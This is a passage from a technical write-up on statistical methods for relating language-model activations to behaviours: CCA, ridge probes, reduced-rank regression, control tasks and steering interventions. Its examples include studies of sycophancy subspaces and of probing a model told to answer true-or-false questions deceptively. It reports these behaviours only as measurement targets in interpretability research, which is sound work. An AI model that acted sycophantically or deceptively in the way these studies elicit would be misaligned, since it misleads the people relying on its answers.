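Formal tests of the weights are less developed than tests of the correlations. *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) notes that the weights have received less recent attention. It cites Zhang and colleagues' 2022 extension of Winkler's permutation method, but the extension tests loadings, not weights.

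### Prompt features that drive both sides

Shuffling breaks every link between activations and outputs, including links that exist only because both depend on the prompt. Suppose prompt length correlates at 0.7 with the activation score and at 0.6 with the output score, and nothing else connects the two scores. They will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This correlation will persist on new templates, and with enough items it will pass any of the tests above.

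If the researcher has measured length, a partial correlation can remove its linear effect:

(r − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²))

where r is the correlation between the two scores. An r of 0.42 falls to zero, and an r of 0.50 falls to 0.14. A curved effect of length would partly survive this adjustment, for instance if the model copes well up to some length and then fails abruptly.

It also helps to run the whole protocol with a small table of prompt features, such as length and topic, in place of the activations. If those features predict the outputs just as well, the activations' score is little evidence that the activations contain anything more than those features.

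Topic is harder to summarise in a number, but the researcher can control for it by subtracting each template's average from its five rows in both tables and then shuffling the outputs only within templates. The subtraction removes anything that is the same for all five wordings, including the topic. Shuffling within templates avoids the problem with shuffled residuals, because each template's rows still average zero afterwards. Length can still differ between wordings, so it needs its own adjustment.

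Removing topic also removes all differences between templates. If a model refuses every wording of a dangerous request and answers every wording of a harmless one, no variation is left to explain. Topic may also be part of the mechanism rather than a nuisance variable. If a model refuses because it has recognised a dangerous topic, the test would show no relation between activations and refusals once the researcher had removed topic, even if those activations produce the refusal.

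## Regression, probes and interventions as alternatives

A linear probe is simpler to fit and to explain than CCA. With one output, such as a refusal label, the canonical ridge also gives the same weights as a ridge-penalised probe. Let c be the list of covariances between the units and the output. The output's own weight cancels out of the canonical ridge objective, which leaves

aᵀc / √(aᵀ(Cxx + κI)a)

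With one output, the weights a = (Cxx + κI)⁻¹c maximise the regularised correlation. Ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus κ times the sum of the squared weights, has the same solution. A penalty on the output side would only divide the correlation by a constant, which leaves the weights unchanged, so regularised CCA adds nothing here to a probe fitted by ridge regression.

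As κ grows, the weights become proportional to c. A unit's covariance with a yes/no label is proportional to the difference between its means in the two classes, so the weights approach the direction of the difference between the class means. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the use of this well-known direction for steering a model's answers back to a 2023 method called inference-time intervention.

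### What CCA adds with several outputs

If the weights b on five graded outputs are fixed in advance, the weighted sum Yb is a single column, so the best activation weights are those of the ridge probe for Yb. They are also a weighted sum of the five separate probes' weights if all five probes use the same κ. The canonical ridge therefore adds only a way of choosing b, which has four free numbers because its scale doesn't matter.

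Other methods choose b differently:

| Method | Activation weights | Choice of b |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ridge regressions | one ridge probe per output | none |
| Canonical ridge, penalty on X only | ridge probe for Yb | the best-predicted combination, relative to its variance |
| Reduced-rank regression with a ridge | ridge probe for Yb | the combination with the most predicted variance, for b of length one |
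| PLS | covariances with Yb | the largest covariance, for a and b of length one |

Reduced-rank regression predicts all the outputs from a few shared weighted sums of the activations. *Higher-Order Low-Rank Regression* (2016) explains that this can help because ridge regression with several outputs is equivalent to fitting each output separately, which works poorly when the outputs are correlated and depend on fewer weighted sums than there are outputs. With 50 activation components and five outputs, separate regressions estimate 250 coefficients, while a regression with one shared weighted sum estimates only 54.

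Fitting the outputs together can greatly reduce the number of items needed. Suppose each of the five outputs correlates at 0.5 with the same weighted sum of the components, and the rest of their variation is independent. Their average then correlates with that sum at 0.79. With 200 items and no penalty, a regression fitted to one output predicts it on new items with a correlation of about 0.35. A regression fitted to the average predicts each output with a correlation of about 0.46, which a separate regression would need about 790 items to match. Reduced-rank regression has to estimate the output weights, so its reduction is somewhat smaller.

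Sharing a direction across outputs helps by averaging out independent errors. If all five graders make the same mistakes, their average is no better than one grader's scores. But when two unrelated outputs depend on different directions, a model with one shared direction will predict at least one of them badly. The researcher can choose the number of shared directions by cross-validation, and choosing five is equivalent to fitting separate regressions.

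The best shared direction also depends on the prompts. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, keeps the connections between two groups of neurons fixed and changes only how the input varies. The best single direction can still change, because a different part of the output becomes more predictable.

### Two graders who nearly agree

CCA is itself a reduced-rank regression on whitened outputs. Donnat and Tuzhilina (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions*, turn this into a procedure:

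1. Whiten the outputs, so that they have variance one and don't correlate with each other.
2. Regress the whitened outputs on the activations.
3. Run a singular value decomposition on the table of coefficients and keep the leading directions.
4. Rescale the activation weights so that the weighted sums have variance one and don't correlate, and convert the output weights back to the original columns.

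Whitening can give a lot of influence to trivial variation. Suppose two graders score every answer, and their scores each have variance one and correlate at 0.98. The sum of the scores has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.98 = 3.96, and the difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. The sum varies 99 times as much, yet CCA treats the two alike. *Supervised Multivariate Learning with Simultaneous Feature Auto-grouping and Dimension Reduction* (2021) proves an equivalent result, that CCA is a reduced-rank regression whose errors are weighted by the inverse of the outputs' covariance. A squared error in predicting the difference therefore counts 99 times as much as an equal one in predicting the sum.

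One weighted sum of the activations might correlate at 0.6 with the sum of the two graders' scores, and another, uncorrelated with the first, at 0.7 with the difference between those scores, perhaps because one grader scores long answers slightly higher. CCA would rank the difference first because its correlation is higher. The relation is real, so it would pass held-out scoring and a permutation test, but it concerns only 1 per cent of the variance in the scores. Reduced-rank regression compares predicted variances, which are 0.6² × 3.96 = 1.43 for the sum and 0.7² × 0.04 = 0.02 for the difference, so it would rank the sum first.

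The problem is visible in the output loadings, which are only 0.1 and −0.1 even though CCA gives the graders weights of 5 and −5. Averaging the graders before the analysis avoids it, and so does a small ridge penalty on the outputs. In this example, any κy above about 0.007 puts the sum first. Donnat and Tuzhilina argue for constraining only the high-dimensional table, since sparsity in a table with few columns brings little benefit. That is a good argument against sparse output weights, but a small ridge penalty is still useful when outputs are near-duplicates. If the two columns were ratings of helpfulness and honesty, however, the small difference between them might be what the researcher wants to explain.

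### PLS weights that agree and are wrong

PLS inverts neither covariance matrix, so it can run on 4,096 units and 200 items. But as the brain simulations showed, its weights are biased towards the largest principal component, so they can look stable when they are wrong. Unreliable CCA weights are easier to spot because they change from sample to sample. In the simulations by Helmer and colleagues, CCA weights from different small samples had an average cosine near zero. PLS loadings were even more stable than PLS weights, but they were also biased. A difference-of-means probe shares this bias because it is PLS with a yes/no label.

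PLS also performs less well as features are added. Its errors tracked samples/features^1.5 more closely than samples per feature. By that rule, doubling the number of features would require about 2.8 times as many samples to keep errors similar.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes can be misleading too, and researchers have developed checks that would also work for CCA. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own capacity to learn. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. Because words recur, a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's tag. The difference between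 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Limiting the rank or the hidden layer, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences could all raise selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not do so reliably. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

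For an evaluation set built from templates, the equivalent control assigns each template a random row of outputs, which all its wordings share. If wordings of one template appear in both the training and test sets, a probe or a CCA fit can score well by recognising the template. When whole templates are held out, the control score should be close to zero, so a high score indicates a leak between the two sets.

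*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the control task as artificial. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for that task just memorises each word's tag. A control aimed at a specific confounder is easier to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average difference in AUROC, the probability that a random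 positive example scores above a random negative one, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Probes trained on small labelled sets

Some probes need surprisingly few examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models, then tested them on 14 separate sets of conversations. The main results are for one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT. The table gives the range of average AUROC across four models that wrote the training data from a detailed prompt:

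| What the probe detects | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.78–0.82 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Harmful replies | 0.60–0.67 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.57–0.62 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70 with the label, if the classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A probe can therefore find a strong relation with far fewer than the 50 samples per feature needed in the brain simulations for a true correlation of 0.3.

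Checkervarty attributes most of the difference between concepts to how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. Within a single kind, probes for all three concepts needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples to achieve half of the possible gain. Probes for high-stakes situations carried over almost fully to the other kinds, but probes for instruction-following did not. Eighty items about one way of failing to follow instructions may therefore be little help in detecting the others, which would limit CCA as much as it limits probes.

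The counts leave out another 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per concept, which the training procedure used to decide when to stop. These came from the same sources as the test sets. A researcher with only 80 labelled items would have to make that decision by cross-validation within the 80.

Accurate predictions also don't show that the property is prominent in the layer. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two-dimensional points through networks with random weights. About 100 hidden units were enough for a linear probe to recover the points almost perfectly, as it did from trained networks. Predicting the activations from the points separated the trained networks from the random ones. At 1,024 units, the R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on its weights and about 0.2 for a random one. The canonical ridge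 score approaches this reverse R² as the penalty on X grows without limit, with no penalty on Y. An untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline for CCA as well as for probes.

### Removing and adding directions

A researcher can separately test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations and letting the model continue. For a direction v of length one and an activation vector h, replacing h with h − (v·h)v removes the direction, and replacing it with h + αv adds the direction with strength α. If the output changes more than it does for random directions of the same size, the direction affects the output.

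The canonical weights are usually the wrong vector to add to the activations. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.8 for unit 1 and −0.4 for unit 2, so adding them would lower unit 2 even though it was uncorrelated with the output. Multiplying the weights by Cxx gives (0.6, 0), the direction in which the activations change as the score rises. For plain CCA with a yes/no label, this product is again proportional to the difference between the class means.

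Removing one direction can also give misleading results, because the output may stay the same if the model uses a copy of the same information in another unit.

Wang and colleagues, whose CCA comparisons concerned sycophancy, tested the causes of repetition in the same 23 models. They found a small subspace for repetition in each model in the same way as for sycophancy, by selecting units and reducing them to principal components. The researchers then changed each activation vector x to

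x + αUUᵀ(x − μ)

where the columns of U span the subspace and μ is the average activation. At α = −1, the vector's deviation from the average within the subspace disappears. At −2 it is reversed, and at +2 it is three times as large.

Going from −2 to +2 raised the repetition rate in all 23 models, by 0.119 on average. The largest rise was from 0.322 to 0.840, in a small Qwen model. Scaling selected units directly had a smaller effect, 0.029 on average, in the same direction for every model. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is, usually changed little, so a general breakdown of the model is an unlikely explanation. These results are good evidence that the subspaces influence repetition, but not that CCA finds such subspaces, because CCA was not used to choose them.

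Their sycophancy results also show that a subspace can separate a behaviour well but have little effect on it. The subspace for Qwen2.5-32B separated sycophantic from other responses best, with a score of 10.26, but its estimated effect on the behaviour was only 0.03. The instruction-tuned Mistral-Small had the lowest separation score, 5.61, but a larger estimated effect, 0.24. Across the 23 models, the two measures correlate at about −0.3, which could be due to chance with so few models.

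Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within one model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many learned features, and ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

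Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The gap was narrower, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when the features were ranked on half of the data and tested on the other half. The flips didn't make the model more honest. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

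### CCA as a way to choose what to test

Correlations are still useful because interventions take a lot of compute, and CCA can narrow down which ones to test. Suppose a researcher is studying five outputs of a 32-layer model on 300 items, with four steering strengths. Steering each layer separately along one probe direction per output takes 192,000 runs of the model. Recording the activations takes 300 runs, and fitting CCA to them takes little compute. Testing one shared direction in each of the three best layers then takes 3,600 runs.

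Researchers already use probes to select attention heads and layers. Inference-time intervention trains a separate probe on each attention head and uses the probes' validation accuracy to choose which heads to steer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses a layer by cross-validated AUROC. CCA would have the advantage of finding a single candidate direction for several related outputs, but reduced-rank regression can also do this, with less risk of finding a direction that reflects a trivial difference between graders.

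The layer most correlated with the output may be the wrong one to test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions contained only weak traces of the count, but swapping them between images could change the answer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read at those positions, but swapping had no such effect. A shortlist based on correlation alone would have favoured the final layers, so it is worth adding a few evenly spaced layers, or layers where gradients show that the output is sensitive to the activations. The items used to choose the directions should differ from those used to test them.
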